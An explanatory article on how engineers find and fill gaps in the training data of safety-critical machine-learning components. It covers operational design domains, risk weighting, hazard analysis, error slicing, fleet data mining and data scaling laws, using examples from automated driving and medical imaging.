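# Updating training data to reduce the safety risk of machine-learning components

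## What is a dataset update, and which risk is it meant to reduce?

A dataset update is a deliberate change to the data a machine-learning component learns from, followed by retraining and retesting. Such a component is one part of a larger system, and it learns its behaviour from data instead of following hand-written rules. Examples are the pedestrian detector in a car and the program that reads X-ray images in a hospital. These components can fail dangerously when they meet something missing from their training data, such as heavy rain or patients from another hospital. Engineers update the dataset to make such failures rarer.

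### Learning from examples

In ordinary software, a programmer writes down what the program should do, and a reviewer can check the code against that specification. Pedestrian recognition is hard to specify this way. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) uses it as an example, arguing that rules only partly capture a human category like "pedestrian" and examples have to supply the rest.

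So engineers collect examples. For a detector, each example is an image with a label that gives the right answer (here, a box around each pedestrian). The model, usually a neural network with millions of adjustable numbers, produces its own answer for each image, and a formula called the loss function measures how far that answer is from the label. *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2019) describes training as aiming for the model that makes this error smallest. In a neural network, the training procedure reduces the error by adjusting the numbers a little at a time.

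A condition with no examples in the training data adds nothing to the measured error, so training doesn't push the model towards the right answer there. The model may still get it right, and a detector trained on horses and cows will quite possibly detect a donkey, but the engineers have no assurance that it will. Salay and Czarnecki therefore deny that a training set, which is necessarily incomplete, can stand in for a specification that covers a potentially infinite set of cases.

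Every training set leaves something out, and engineers use the operational design domain (ODD) to decide which omissions matter. The ODD is the stated set of conditions under which a system or component should work. The term belongs to driving automation, and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2022) defines it in ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*. The conditions can concern place, time, the environment or the system itself, such as its speed. The idea also applies to medicine. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, note that the developers of a cancer-screening component must define which types and configurations of X-ray device it may receive images from, because performance can vary between them. A dataset gap is a condition inside the ODD that the training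 data lacks or has too few samples of. For example, if a shuttle bus runs only in Singapore, the absence of snow from its training data is not a gap.

Engineers divide their data into three parts. They train the model on the training set and use the development set, which many engineers call the validation set, to choose between models. In *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, Hawkins (2025) works through the design of a traffic-sign detector for British roads. The developers train many candidate models and compare them on the fifth of the images that they had set aside. The chosen model's score on those images is somewhat higher than it would be on new ones, because the developers chose the model for that score. Engineers therefore don't use the third part, the test set, until they have chosen a model. In Hawkins's example, people outside the development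 team assemble the test set.

A common mistake that undermines this separation, described in *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025), is to put successive frames of one video into both the training set and the test set. The frames look nearly the same, so a model that has merely memorised the training frame will do well on the test frame. Such memorising is called overfitting, and according to the University of York's *Sufficiency of training data*, its sign is a marked drop in performance from training data to test data.

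### From a missing animal to a collision

UL Solutions' *Safety-Related Systems in Road Vehicles with Artificial Intelligence Are Addressed in ISO/PAS* (2025) gives an example of how a gap in a dataset can lead to an accident. Suppose a team forgets to include wild boar in the specification for a car's object detector. The data collected from that specification then contains no pictures of boar, and the team trains the model on it. If the model later misses a boar on the road or mistakes it for something else, the car may hit it.

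The car's camera works and its software runs as written, so functional safety, the older discipline that deals with faults, does not cover the problem. ISO 21448 covers such cases. The detector has a functional insufficiency, a weakness of specification or performance that can cause harm even when nothing is broken. The boar on the road is the triggering condition, the circumstance in operation that turns the insufficiency into hazardous behaviour. Either can exist for years without the other. ISO applied the same reasoning to AI in *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), also known as ISO/PAS 8800.

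The definition covers insufficiencies of specification and of performance, which call for different updates. ISO gives an uncommon road sign that the specification never mentions as an example of an insufficiency of specification, and the forgotten boar is another. If the specification had listed the boar but the collectors had found only a dozen pictures, the weakness would be in performance, and the team could respond by collecting more pictures. A team that forgot the boar has probably left it out of the test set too, so the component can pass every test and still fail on the road. That team has to correct the specification before it collects any images.

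A machine-learning component can also miss a boar without the vehicle hitting it, because radar may detect the animal or the driver may brake. ISO distinguishes the wrong output of one element from the hazardous behaviour of the whole vehicle, and both from harm, which occurs only if the situation allows it and nobody regains control in time. Hawkins and colleagues accordingly let engineers demand less of a machine-learning component when a redundant part that does not use machine learning backs it up.

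False detections can also be dangerous. In another of ISO's examples, an emergency braking system on a highway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes. Hawkins likewise treats false detections of stop signs as a safety matter, because a car that stops without cause may be hit from behind. An update that reduces missed detections by making the model produce more detections of every kind can therefore replace one hazard with another.

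### Completeness and representativeness

Two different properties of a dataset matter here, and they can conflict. Writers often treat them as one. EASA, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, joins them with a slash when it lists the challenges of machine learning in aviation.

Completeness means that the dataset contains enough examples of every relevant condition in the ODD. In Abbaspour and colleagues' examples, a dataset is incomplete if it has no night images although the car will drive at night, or if it has only a few images of obstacles close to the car. Representativeness means that conditions appear in the same proportions as in operation. A log of a million kilometres of everyday driving is representative of that driving, but it may be incomplete, for example because it contains no boar. A dataset with as many images of heavy rain as of dry weather may be complete, but it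 is representative of almost no country's climate.

For training, completeness usually matters more than representativeness. Salay and Czarnecki note that even a representative training set may hold too few safety-critical cases, because these are often rare. Engineers commonly compute the loss as an average over the training examples, so if heavy rain makes up 2% of the images, a model can do badly on all the heavy-rain images and still reach a low average loss. Engineers may therefore over-represent rare hazards. Hawkins requires an equal number of samples for each road sign in the British regulations.

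Completeness requires a lot of data, though. Hawkins also requires samples for each viable combination of six features: rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obscured signs and damaged signs. Each feature has three or four levels, which makes 1,728 combinations before impossible ones are removed. The example has 43 classes of sign, which brings the total to more than 74,000 combinations, while the whole collection holds about 52,000 images.

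Data for estimating risk, by contrast, must reflect how often each condition occurs. Hawkins warns against balancing the test set the way the training data is balanced. But the test set in the example also differs from typical British driving, because its makers add images from the extremes of each range and combinations that are hard even for human drivers, such as fog with an obscured sign in low light. These additions help find weaknesses, but they make the plain average error a poor measure of risk on the road unless someone first works out the error for each condition and weights it by how common the condition is.

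### Exposure, error and severity

ISO defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and the severity of that harm. For a machine-learning component that works under many conditions, a simple way to write this is as a sum:

risk = Σ (exposure × error rate × severity), summed over all conditions

Exposure is the share of operation that takes place under a condition. The error rate is the probability of a dangerous error under that condition. Severity is the average harm from such an error. In this simple form, severity must also account for the chance that the radar or the driver prevents the accident. The conditions must not overlap, or the sum counts some driving twice.

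In an invented example, a detector's errors are equally severe in all conditions. Heavy rain makes up 2% of driving, and the detector errs in 20% of cases there and 1% of cases elsewhere. An update cuts the error rate in heavy rain to 5% and leaves the rate in other conditions unchanged.

| Condition | Exposure | Error before | Contribution before | Error after | Contribution after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
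| Heavy rain | 2% | 20% | 0.40% | 5% | 0.10% |
| All else | 98% | 1% | 0.98% | 1% | 0.98% |
| Total | 100% | | 1.38% | | 1.08% |

Before the update, rain makes up one-fiftieth of the driving but accounts for 29% of the errors, so it is a good place to start. But cutting the error rate in rain by three-quarters lowers total errors by only about 22%, and even eliminating errors in rain would lower the total by only 29%. The remaining errors are spread over ordinary driving. Lowering the error rate there from 1% to 0.7% would reduce total errors by almost exactly as much as the whole rain update.

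These figures depend heavily on the assumption that all errors are equally severe. Wet roads lengthen braking distances, so an error in heavy rain may do more harm. If it did three times the harm of an error in other conditions, rain would account for 55% of the risk, and the same update would remove about 41% of the total risk. Exposure matters just as much. In a city where it rains heavily 10% of the time, the same car would have a total error of 2.9% before the update, with the same model and dataset.

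The calculation also shows how an unrepresentative test set can mislead. Suppose that testers use equal numbers of images for four levels of rain, from none to heavy, so that heavy rain makes up a quarter of the test. The average error falls from 5.75% to 2%, an apparent improvement of 65%, when the real improvement is 22%. The error rate for each condition is still sound, and weighting these rates by true exposure corrects the average.

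### The kinds of update

Most of the following changes appear in Hawkins's traffic-sign example, where the developers started with images taken in Germany and had to adapt them to British roads. They made the changes before training the model, but the same operations apply to a component already in use.

- Engineers can add new recordings, by sending out vehicles to look for the missing condition or by drawing on what cars already in use have recorded.
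- They can add altered copies of existing samples, which is called augmentation; Hawkins's developers use simple mathematical models to put fog into clear images.
- They can add synthetic data from a simulator or a generative model, which suits scenes that are too rare or too dangerous to stage.
- They can remove samples, as the developers do with German signs that have no place on British roads.
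- They can relabel samples, either to correct mistakes or to redraw the classes; the developers merge several scarce wildlife warning signs into one class, at the price that the detector no longer tells them apart.
- They can reweight samples, so that some count for more in training than others, or get a similar effect by leaving out part of an overfull class, as the developers do with speed-limit signs.

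In practice, teams repeat this loop many times. Abbaspour and colleagues describe a "data flywheel", in which engineers collect wrong predictions and wrong labels from a deployed system, send them for relabelling, retrain the model on the corrected data and redeploy it.

Changing the training data is one of several ways to reduce risk. ISO 21448 also provides for modifying the system, for example with a better sensor, restricting what the function may do, and handing control back to the driver. Engineers can also narrow the ODD or monitor the component while it runs. Some of these measures take effect once installed, whereas a data change works only through the retrained model. Adding a thousand pictures of boar may raise detection from almost nothing to a satisfactory level, or it may achieve little because a dark animal at night barely shows up on the camera. When a model fails its tests,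 Ashmore and colleagues send engineers back to the data or the training method, and Hawkins and colleagues accept that the requirements may also need to be reviewed.

Retraining also changes the numbers that the component uses for dry roads and clear skies. In the invented example, the error outside heavy rain may not stay at 1%. If it rose to 1.31%, that would cancel the entire gain.

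## How do engineers find out what a training set is missing?

To find gaps in a dataset, engineers work out from the safety requirements what the data should contain, and compare the dataset with that list before they train a model. After training, they study where the model fails, first on stored data and later on the road. The list covers only conditions that somebody thought of. The model's failures can reveal others, but only among conditions it has already been run in.

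### From safety requirements to data requirements

Hawkins and colleagues illustrate the first approach with a car approaching a pedestrian crossing. The safety requirement is that, from 50 metres away, the component identifies the people on or near the crossing in their correct positions. Engineers cannot train a model directly on that requirement, so they translate it into performance and robustness requirements. Performance requirements set how accurate the model must be. In this example, it must detect people with an accuracy of at least 0.93 and place them within 5 pixels of their true position. Robustness requirements set the conditions under which it must stay that accurate, which here are the full range of lighting the car will meet and any pose a person may take.

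The second translation turns these into data requirements. If the detector must work in changing light, the engineers need images from all times of day. Hawkins and colleagues list sunlight, cloud, country roads with headlights and streets with urban lighting. A team with that list can search its dataset for headlight images and discover that it has none, but it might never look if the requirement were only "varied lighting".

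Ashmore and colleagues group data requirements under four properties: relevance, completeness, balance and accuracy. Relevant samples match the intended use, so aerial pictures of roads are not relevant for a component in a car. Balance, unlike completeness, concerns only the proportions within the dataset, such as equal numbers of samples for each class. Accuracy covers both the sensors and the labels.

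A dataset can have balanced classes and still be unbalanced in other ways. Hawkins and colleagues cite a DeepMind model for detecting acute kidney failure, for which 93.6% of the training data came from men. Counting sick and healthy patients would not have revealed this imbalance. To check for it, someone first had to list sex as a relevant feature.

Poor labels can also look like missing data. Ashmore and colleagues ask whether a person walking astride a bicycle is a pedestrian or a cyclist. If labellers disagree, the model gets contradictory labels for such people even though the dataset includes them. In a study that Hawkins and colleagues cite, three retinal specialists first labelled images by majority vote, then settled their disagreements case by case. With the second set of labels and no new images, the same model made 30% fewer errors.

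The operational design domain (ODD) doesn't cover everything the training set needs. Ashmore and colleagues distinguish a fly on the camera lens, which belongs to the environment, from a cracked lens, which is a fault in the system. Engineers who derive their data requirements only from weather and road types will leave out the cracked lens, so they have to go through the system's possible faults separately.

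*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) applies the whole procedure to a pedestrian emergency-braking system that runs in a simulator. The team kept the ODD as small as they could, but the safety case was still large, with 34 pieces of evidence. They found that using a simulator particularly limited the validity of negative examples, the images from which a model learns what is not a pedestrian. The difficulty probably extends beyond simulators, because a safety requirement specifies what to detect, and nobody can list everything else that might be standing by a road.

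### A stop-sign detector for British roads

Hawkins's traffic-sign example, which the British standards body BSI published in January 2025, follows these steps through to a tested model. It begins with the number of stop signs that a car may miss per 1,000 miles. Engineers use the number of signs the car will pass in that distance to convert this limit into an acceptable probability of missing any one sign. The camera photographs each sign many times as the car approaches, and the car needs room to brake, so the component must correctly detect a stop sign on the car's path in 95% of the frames in which the sign is within 80 metres. Two further requirements limit false detections and set a maximum error of 1.2 metres for the reported position.

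A detector can reach the 95% figure despite a gap in its training data. If it misses each sign in one frame out of twenty, the car is unaffected because the neighbouring frames still show the sign. But a detector also scores 95% if it detects nineteen signs in every frame and never detects the twentieth, and the car then drives past that sign. A condition missing from the training data tends to cause this kind of complete miss, because the condition usually lasts for the whole approach.

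Hawkins then combines the three requirements into one score, the mean average precision. It rises when the model finds more signs, when more of its detections are right, and when its boxes overlap the true ones more closely. The model must score at least 0.90 across the stated ranges of all six features, such as rain and fog. Engineers also have to justify the threshold, for instance by converting box overlap into metres on the road, a calculation Hawkins describes but does not carry out. The calculation matters because a combined score allows trade-offs. A model with very precise boxes may reach 0.90 while missing more signs than a model with looser ones.

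The data must meet five requirements. The images must resemble those from the vehicle's own camera, and the signs must be ones found on British roads. Each bounding box must enclose the entire sign, even if a branch hides part of it. The data must also contain the same number of examples of each sign and cover every viable combination of conditions.

The developers checked their roughly 52,000 German images against each requirement. The camera that took the images was a different model from the vehicle's, but the developers accepted it because it had the same resolution and comparable performance. When they counted the images by condition, they found too few with heavy rain. They filled the shortfall with synthetic images, using generative AI for rain and glare, and inspected a random sample.

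This check could miss at least two kinds of gap. Hawkins doesn't mention a search for British signs that never appear in Germany, although requiring equal numbers of every sign in the British regulations should expose them. Snow is also not among the six features, so a dataset could satisfy all five requirements without one snowy image. Hawkins calls the list simplified, and a real project would use a longer one, but engineers would still count only the features they had listed.

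Testing revealed a limit in haze that the counts had not. The team expected fog to be hard for this camera and wanted the detector to spot stop signs in fog at least as well as a competent human driver. They used a method called DeepCert to add increasing amounts of artificial haze to test images until the model's score fell below 0.90. The score stayed at or above that threshold up to a haze perturbation of 0.5. Hawkins doesn't relate that figure to the low, medium and high fog in the requirements, or to what a driver can see, so engineers would still have to find out whether the limit falls inside the ODD. If it does, they can revise the data or the design, or agree that the car won't drive in thicker fog.

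### Hazard analysis of a dataset

Counting images can show that a dataset has few purple cars and few wheelchair users at night, but not which shortage could kill someone. Carter, Chan and colleagues (2023) criticise most existing checks for this in *Proposing the Use of Hazard Analysis for Machine Learning Data Sets*. They propose that engineers analyse the hazards of missing data before they collect any, so that they can prioritise safety-critical features.

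One suitable technique is the hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, which chemical engineers developed for process plants. A group of experts takes each part of a system in turn and combines it with guidewords such as "no", "less" and "wrong" to generate possible deviations. Abbaspour and colleagues apply it to datasets and give missing night-time pedestrians as an example. A full line of such a study might look like this (the details beyond the deviation are invented):

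| Step | Entry |
|---|---|
| Part of the dataset | Pedestrians, by time of day |
| Guideword | No |
| Deviation | No image shows a pedestrian at night |
| Possible cause | The collection vehicles drove only during office hours |
| Effect on the model | It misses people who are dark against a dark background |
| Effect on the vehicle | It brakes late or not at all |
| Existing safeguard | Radar, which may not pick out a person beside a parked car |
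| New data requirement | Training, development and test sets each contain pedestrians at night, on lit and unlit roads, at all distances from which the car must be able to stop |

The last line is more detailed than "add night images". By tracing the effect as far as braking, the experts learn that distance matters as well as darkness. They also learn that the test set needs the same images. A HAZOP is qualitative, so they can't use it to work out how many images to collect.

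Experts can also apply the guidewords to the data requirements. Under one of Abbaspour and colleagues' sample requirements, a dataset includes pedestrians only if no more than 70% of the body is hidden. Their tests check that the images meet this limit. A HAZOP team would ask how the detector responds to a child who is 80% hidden behind a parked car, a case the requirement deliberately excludes.

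Some evidence suggests that such lists pick out real difficulties. In *CV-HAZOP* (2015), Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues applied the technique to computer vision in general. Nine experts took a year to compile more than 900 hazards. Zendel and colleagues then marked the hazards in two popular test datasets for stereo vision, in which a program judges distance from a pair of cameras. Six well-known programs did clearly worse at the marked hazards than on average. A follow-up, *Test Data for Dependable Computer Vision Applications*, found that existing stereo datasets concentrate on standard situations and contain few of the hazards.

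None of this shows that the list is complete. It had grown to 1,469 entries by the time Carter and colleagues wrote, so the first year's work had presumably missed a good deal. They put forward their broader proposal, to analyse the hazards of training data, for discussion and do not test whether it finds gaps that counting would miss.

Abbaspour and colleagues compare HAZOP with three other techniques, each of which approaches the dataset from a different side:

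- A fault tree starts from an accident and works back to its causes. Suppose the car hits a pedestrian at night. The tree shows that the camera and the radar both had to miss the person, and if engineers know how often each does, they can estimate how much a gap in the camera's data matters. But somebody has to name the accident first, so a hazard nobody has thought of gets no tree.
- Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), the method Carter and colleagues use as their example, works in the opposite direction. Engineers go through the parts of the dataset, or the steps by which they collect and label it, and work out what follows if one goes wrong. This catches humdrum mistakes, such as a batch of images that never reached the labellers. Because it usually takes one failure at a time, it can miss combinations, like a shortage of night images that is harmless except in rain.
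- System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) looks for unsafe interactions even where every part does its job. Say one team raises the car's permitted speed, so that the detector now has to recognise people further away, and the team responsible for the data hears nothing about it. No image is wrong and no step has failed, but the dataset now has a gap. STPA can find such cases, at the price of producing so many scenarios that engineers struggle to rank them.

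Torc's *Introducing the ML FMEA* (2025) notes that ISO 21448 describes the need to analyze how engineers train a machine-learning component offline. Carter and colleagues recommend that, after the analysis, engineers fill what gaps they can in the training set, compensate for others with requirements on the rest of the system, and report any that remain to the certification authority.

### Errors by slice

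Once they have trained a model, engineers can look for gaps that nobody listed. The simplest way is to divide the development set into slices, which are subsets that share a condition, and calculate the error rate for each. If a pedestrian detector misses 2% of people overall but 15% of people with umbrellas, engineers should examine the umbrella cases more closely.

This method requires images of umbrellas and a label for them. In the traffic-sign example, the development set has about 10,000 images for more than 74,000 combinations of conditions and classes, so most combinations have no images there and engineers can't calculate an error rate for them. The method gives no result for the worst gaps, which are conditions absent from every part of the data.

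Automatic slice discovery removes the need for labels. A program groups images that a neural network represents similarly, and engineers examine the groups on which the model performs badly. In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) tested the method on a model that detects enlarged hearts in chest X-rays. Their dataset held 223,228 images, with more than 80 recorded factors about the patients and the images. When they divided the test images by recorded factors such as age, race or other illnesses, accuracy ranged from 0.80 to 0.94. Across the program's 15 groups, it ranged from 0.61 to 0.92. The share of enlarged hearts that the model detected ranged from 39% to 60% across the recorded factors and from 10% to 98% across the program's groups. The group with the 10% detection rate consisted largely of heavy men.

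The main comparison makes the method look somewhat better than it is. The program forms its groups partly from the model's predictions, and the group with an accuracy of 0.61 consists almost entirely of images that the model called positive. Such a group will have a very high detection rate and many false alarms regardless of how the patients differ. Bissoto and colleagues describe two other low-scoring groups partly by their positive predictions. Without these three groups, accuracy ranges from 0.83 to 0.92, a narrower range than the one across the recorded factors. The low detection rates in some of the remaining groups are harder to dismiss, though sorting by prediction may have contributed to those too.

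A second difficulty is working out what the images in a group have in common. Two of the groups contained many patients with support devices such as tubes and drains, yet the model found 39% of enlarged hearts in one and 15% in the other. The recorded factors did not explain the difference. Before an engineer could ask a hospital for more images, a radiologist would have to look through the existing ones to work out what kind are needed.

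A weak slice doesn't always mean that data is missing. The same model found 59% of enlarged hearts in X-rays taken from back to front, but only 46% in those taken from front to back. Yet the test set contained more than five times as many front-to-back images, and the training set presumably had similar proportions. The more likely explanation, already familiar to radiologists, is that front-to-back imaging magnifies the outline of the heart, which makes enlargement harder to judge. Before ordering more data for a weak slice, engineers should count how much they already have.

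*VISLIX* (2025) notes that search methods designed for whole-image classifiers suit object detectors poorly, because detection depends on individual objects and their surroundings. In a street scene, a detector may correctly find ten people but miss one cyclist. *GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) therefore examines one object at a time. A language model proposes conditions that might cause errors, such as "bicycle at night", drawing on general knowledge and descriptions of the images. A second model scores how well each object fits each condition. If the detector errs more often on objects that fit a condition better, the program keeps that condition as a slice.

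To test this, three experienced researchers studied the mistakes of several models on about 12,000 images and defined 21 slices for object detection. Zhang and colleagues used Precision@10 to measure how well their program recovered these slices. *CB-SLICE* (2026) defines the score by matching each true slice to the discovered slice that fits it best, then taking the ten images or objects ranked most likely to belong to the discovered slice and calculating the share that belong to the true one. The program scored 0.73, compared with 0.63 for the best earlier method. The program did better on missed objects (0.79) than on false detections (0.64).

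The share of the experts' slices that the program found is a more useful figure for someone planning an update. The program proposed 102 slices, which covered 90% of the experts' slices, and about 74% of its proposals corresponded to something the experts had defined. The earlier method proposed 3,666 slices, which covered 71% of the experts' slices, and 36% of its proposals corresponded. A team could review 102 candidates in a few days and would find about a quarter of them to be false leads.

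These rates are probably higher than a team would see on its own data. Zhang and colleagues replaced all predictions outside the experts' slices with correct answers, which removed the stray errors that clutter a real search. The language model that judged whether a slice corresponded had also helped propose the slices. The 90% refers to weaknesses that experts had already spotted in the same images, so it doesn't cover weaknesses the images don't contain. The program also proposed cars almost completely hidden by trees as a possible weakness, but there were too few examples to tell whether the detector really had trouble with them. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that statistical analysis may miss failures that are rare in the evaluation data, and they expect people to remain part of the search.

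### Signals from the road

To find rare conditions, engineers need more driving than they can do themselves. If a car meets a condition once in 10 million kilometres, twenty test cars that each cover 20,000 kilometres a year would meet it about once in 25 years, while 10,000 customers' cars driving the same distance each would meet it about twenty times a year. Borg and colleagues explain that in the validation step of ISO 21448, engineers look for unknown hazardous scenarios and add each one they find to the known ones. A large fleet speeds up this search, provided that something marks the few seconds of recording that contain such a scenario.

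Out-of-distribution detection is one way to find what a training set is missing. Abbaspour and colleagues describe several signals that a car can compute as it drives, because they don't require knowing the correct answer. The software can measure how far the model's internal representation of a new image lies from those of the training images, or check for a drop in the model's confidence. Engineers then look at the images that stand out. The same signals can also serve as a safeguard during operation. This method finds things that look strange, including harmless ones such as a new advertisement on the side of a bus, but it is poor at finding dangerous scenes that look ordinary. To a camera, a dark boar on an unlit road may be nearly indistinguishable from the road itself, so the image resembles thousands in the training set and the model predicts an empty road with high confidence.

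Engineers can run the component in the background while a person drives and compare its output with what the driver does. If the driver brakes hard while the detector reports an empty road, the car saves the recording. A radiologist who overrules an X-ray program provides a similar signal. But drivers also brake for other reasons, such as missing a turning, so somebody has to sort the recordings. The comparison also can't reveal a missed object if the driver doesn't react to it, either because it poses no danger, like a pedestrian safely on the pavement, or because the driver missed it too.

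Cars without drivers need another way to flag poor driving. According to Abbaspour and colleagues, Waymo uses a separate "critic" model to do this in more than 100 million miles of autonomous operation. They also report that by early 2026 Tesla had gathered over 9 billion miles of supervised driving. These figures measure how much driving the companies can search, not what share of the gaps they find. A critic trained on similar data may also have the same gaps as the model it checks.

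Engineers can use incident reports without such a model or a guess about what to look for. They can learn about boar from a collision with one, even if neither the specification nor the test set mentioned them. The drawback is that the harm may already have happened. Reports also cover only what somebody noticed and thought worth reporting, so they leave out most near misses and, in medicine, many missed diagnoses that come to light years later or never.

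An incident report describes a single event, and engineers have to work out which gap in the training set it reveals. If a car hits a boar at dusk on a forest road, the training set might have too few images of boar, of large animals in general, of dusk, or of low, dark shapes against trees. Engineers can test these explanations by finding or making images that vary one feature at a time. If they settle on boar too quickly, they may collect a thousand pictures of boar in daylight without making the detector any better at dusk.

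## How are missing conditions added, and how much does each method help?

Engineers who find that the training data lacks a condition, such as boar at dusk, can record it, search existing recordings for it, change how they use the images they already have, or make artificial ones. In the experiments that allow a comparison, a new real recording helps more than an artificial one but costs more to obtain and label. The gains from almost every method shrink as the dataset grows.

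### Targeted collection

The most direct method is to record the missing conditions. *Towards Safer Cities* (2026) describes how to turn a list of gaps into a recording plan for city driving. Engineers choose places with the right roads, use a weather service such as Open-Meteo to choose the day, and directly control any conditions that concern the vehicle. After the drives, they check the new recordings against the ODD.

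One drive can fill several gaps in the training data. Abbaspour and colleagues treat planning as a series of decisions in which engineers try to cover as many unmet requirements as they can in the fewest kilometres. For example, a team that lacks data on trams, tunnels and rain at night could make three trips, or it could make one trip on a rainy night in a city with trams and tunnels. After each drive, the team plans the next one around the requirements that remain.

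Kilometres driven are a poor measure of progress, however. Visage Technologies' *Dataset Insufficiencies in ADAS* points out that motorway driving produces a lot of footage quickly but none of car parks or urban junctions. Totals for single conditions can mislead too. BDD100K, a public driving dataset, has plenty of night images, but most show clear weather. A team that set separate targets for night and rain could meet both and still have hardly any images of rainy nights.

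Some events are too dangerous or too rare to wait for, so engineers stage them. For the *Mcity Data Collection for Automated Vehicles Study* (2019), a team designed 18 encounters between vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists at Mcity, the University of Michigan's test site, and recorded 255 runs, in some of which a road user broke the traffic rules. The team also recorded more than 3,000 miles of ordinary driving, where such encounters would have happened only by chance. But the same few vehicles and buildings appear in every staged run, so a model may learn the backdrop along with the event.

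After the driving, somebody has to transfer, store, sort and label the recordings. Visage Technologies cites an estimate that one well-equipped car can produce up to 40 terabytes of raw data in a day. In tests of six labelling tools, *Active Learning for Deep Detection Neural Networks* (2019) found that a person needs at least 35 seconds on average to label the pedestrians in a typical city image. At that rate, labelling only the pedestrians in 100,000 images would take one person about 970 hours, or more than half a working year.

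Adding data for one missing condition can also make the dataset less balanced in other ways. Visage Technologies gives the example of a team that needs pictures of electric kick scooters and collects them mostly in dry, sunny weather, because that is when people ride them. The team reaches its target, but the dataset is now less balanced across weather conditions and still lacks scooters in the rain.

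### Mining a fleet

A company can also use the fleet signals described earlier, such as hard braking, to collect training data. Engineers write a trigger, a small program that runs in each vehicle and picks out moments that might contain the missing condition. The vehicle uploads a few seconds of data around each moment. People label the recordings, and the company retrains and tests the model before sending it back to the fleet.

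Most of the work is separating the wanted events from everything else that sets off the trigger. In February 2026, *VZCrash* (2026) collected 735,000 harsh driving events from about 123,000 vehicles over 48 hours. It confirmed 143 of these as crashes, or about one in 5,000. Nobody could review all the events by hand, so the researchers checked only the 1,000 that their trained models rated most likely to be crashes. The count misses any crash that the models rated lower. Even a crude filter saves much of this work. A simple physical rule raised 780 false alarms, and only 12% of its alarms were real crashes, but a reviewer would have had to check fewer than 900 events.

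Engineers can now search stored images by typing a description, such as "dog on the road". A model trained on both pictures and text ranks the images by how well they match. *SearchAD* (2026) is a benchmark for such searches, with 90 classes that are rare in driving data, including pets.

In *Mcity Data Engine*, Bogdoll, Ananta and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of one round of mining. They wanted roadside cameras in Ann Arbor, Michigan, to detect pedestrians and cyclists better, but their labelled images contained only 1,260. They searched the unlabelled stream with five general-purpose detectors that accept class names in plain words. No detector was reliable alone. The one that found the most people found 44% of them, and 82% of its detections were wrong, so the team counted a detection only if at least three of the five agreed. They kept only images with several people, which discarded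 99.34% of the stream. Labelling 100 of the remaining images brought the total to 2,352 pedestrians and cyclists.

Retraining raised the detector's mean average precision by 17%, but the detector found about 2% fewer people. For this result, Bogdoll and colleagues had left the people in very crowded images out of the training set. When they put these 772 people back, the gain fell to 7%. The added examples were of the right class but in a different setting. They regard finding people in a crowd as a separate task, and examples of people half hidden in a crowd do little to help a model detect a lone cyclist at a junction.

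The choice of which version to keep from a training run mattered as much as the data. The version that detected the most people found 26% more than before, but the share of its detections that were correct fell by 39%. Bogdoll and colleagues preferred a compromise that found 13% more people, with a 6% fall in the share of correct detections. They chose these versions using the same images they used to report the gains, which probably makes the results look better than they are.

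### Diminishing returns

Before a team pays for more driving, it can estimate how much the driving will help. In many experiments, a model's error falls roughly as a power law of the amount of training data, down to a floor:

error = floor + a × n^(−b)

Here n is the amount of data, and engineers find a, b and the floor by fitting the curve to the errors of models trained on datasets of different sizes. Each doubling of the data removes the same fraction of the error above the floor, so it reduces the error by less than the previous doubling did, although it requires twice as much new data.

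Naumann, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, fitted such curves at the chipmaker NVIDIA. They trained a model on between 16 and 8,192 hours of driving. The model looks at camera images and predicts the car's path over the next three seconds, and its error is the distance between the predicted and actual positions at the end. With the error at 16 hours set to 1, the curve was:

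error = 0.543 + 1.358 × hours^(−0.396)

On this curve, doubling the data from 16 to 32 hours cuts the error by 11%. The last doubling added 4,096 hours of driving and cut the measured error by less than 3%, from 0.936 to 0.912 metres. Naumann and colleagues also used the curve to work out how much more driving further improvements would need. The last column below assumes that one car records 2,000 hours a year.

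| Further cut in error | Extra driving | Time for one car |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 4,000 hours | 2 years |
| 3% | about 29,000 hours | 14 or 15 years |
| 5% | about 273,000 hours | 137 years |

This curve levels off at an error floor, so collecting more driving data, however much, would cut the error by at most about 6.6%. The forecasts are probably optimistic too. When Naumann and colleagues fitted the curve to only the smaller datasets, it predicted that the model would need 4,793 hours of data to reach an error that actually took 8,192 hours.

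The error floor depends partly on the model. When Naumann and colleagues swapped the image-processing part of their network for one about twice as large, the new model needed about 3,000 hours to match the old model's best result. A team whose progress has stalled should therefore try a larger model before sending out more cars to collect data.

The curve also describes average driving, and a missing condition barely affects the average. About 5% of NVIDIA's recordings show snow or ice, so another 4,000 hours in the same proportions would include about 200 hours of those conditions. A condition that fills one hour in 10,000 might not appear in those 4,000 hours at all. Targeted collection and mining can add such a condition without paying for the other 9,999 hours.

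Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, studied the question on a much larger scale in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025), using 447,000 hours of driving by human safety drivers. The models receive the positions of nearby road users, rather than camera images, and predict how eight of them will move over the next 11 seconds. The team trained 84 models of different sizes. The error again followed a power law plus a constant, but as a function of computing power. The model and dataset grew together, so the curve doesn't show how much extra data would help by itself. With ten times the computing power, the best combination was a model about 4.3 times as large, trained on about 2.8 times as many examples.

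Baniodeh and colleagues don't know what causes the constant. It may reflect how unpredictable traffic is, in which case more data would not help. Or it may reflect limits of the study, such as overlapping examples and simplified inputs, which new and more varied data might help with.

They also found a cheaper source of data in the other vehicles that a Waymo car records along with its own path. Models trained only on other road users could still predict the Waymo car's path, and ten miles of watching others helped as much as two to three miles of the car's own driving. All the recordings came from the same kind of car, so footage from other sources may be less useful.

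### Better predictions and better driving

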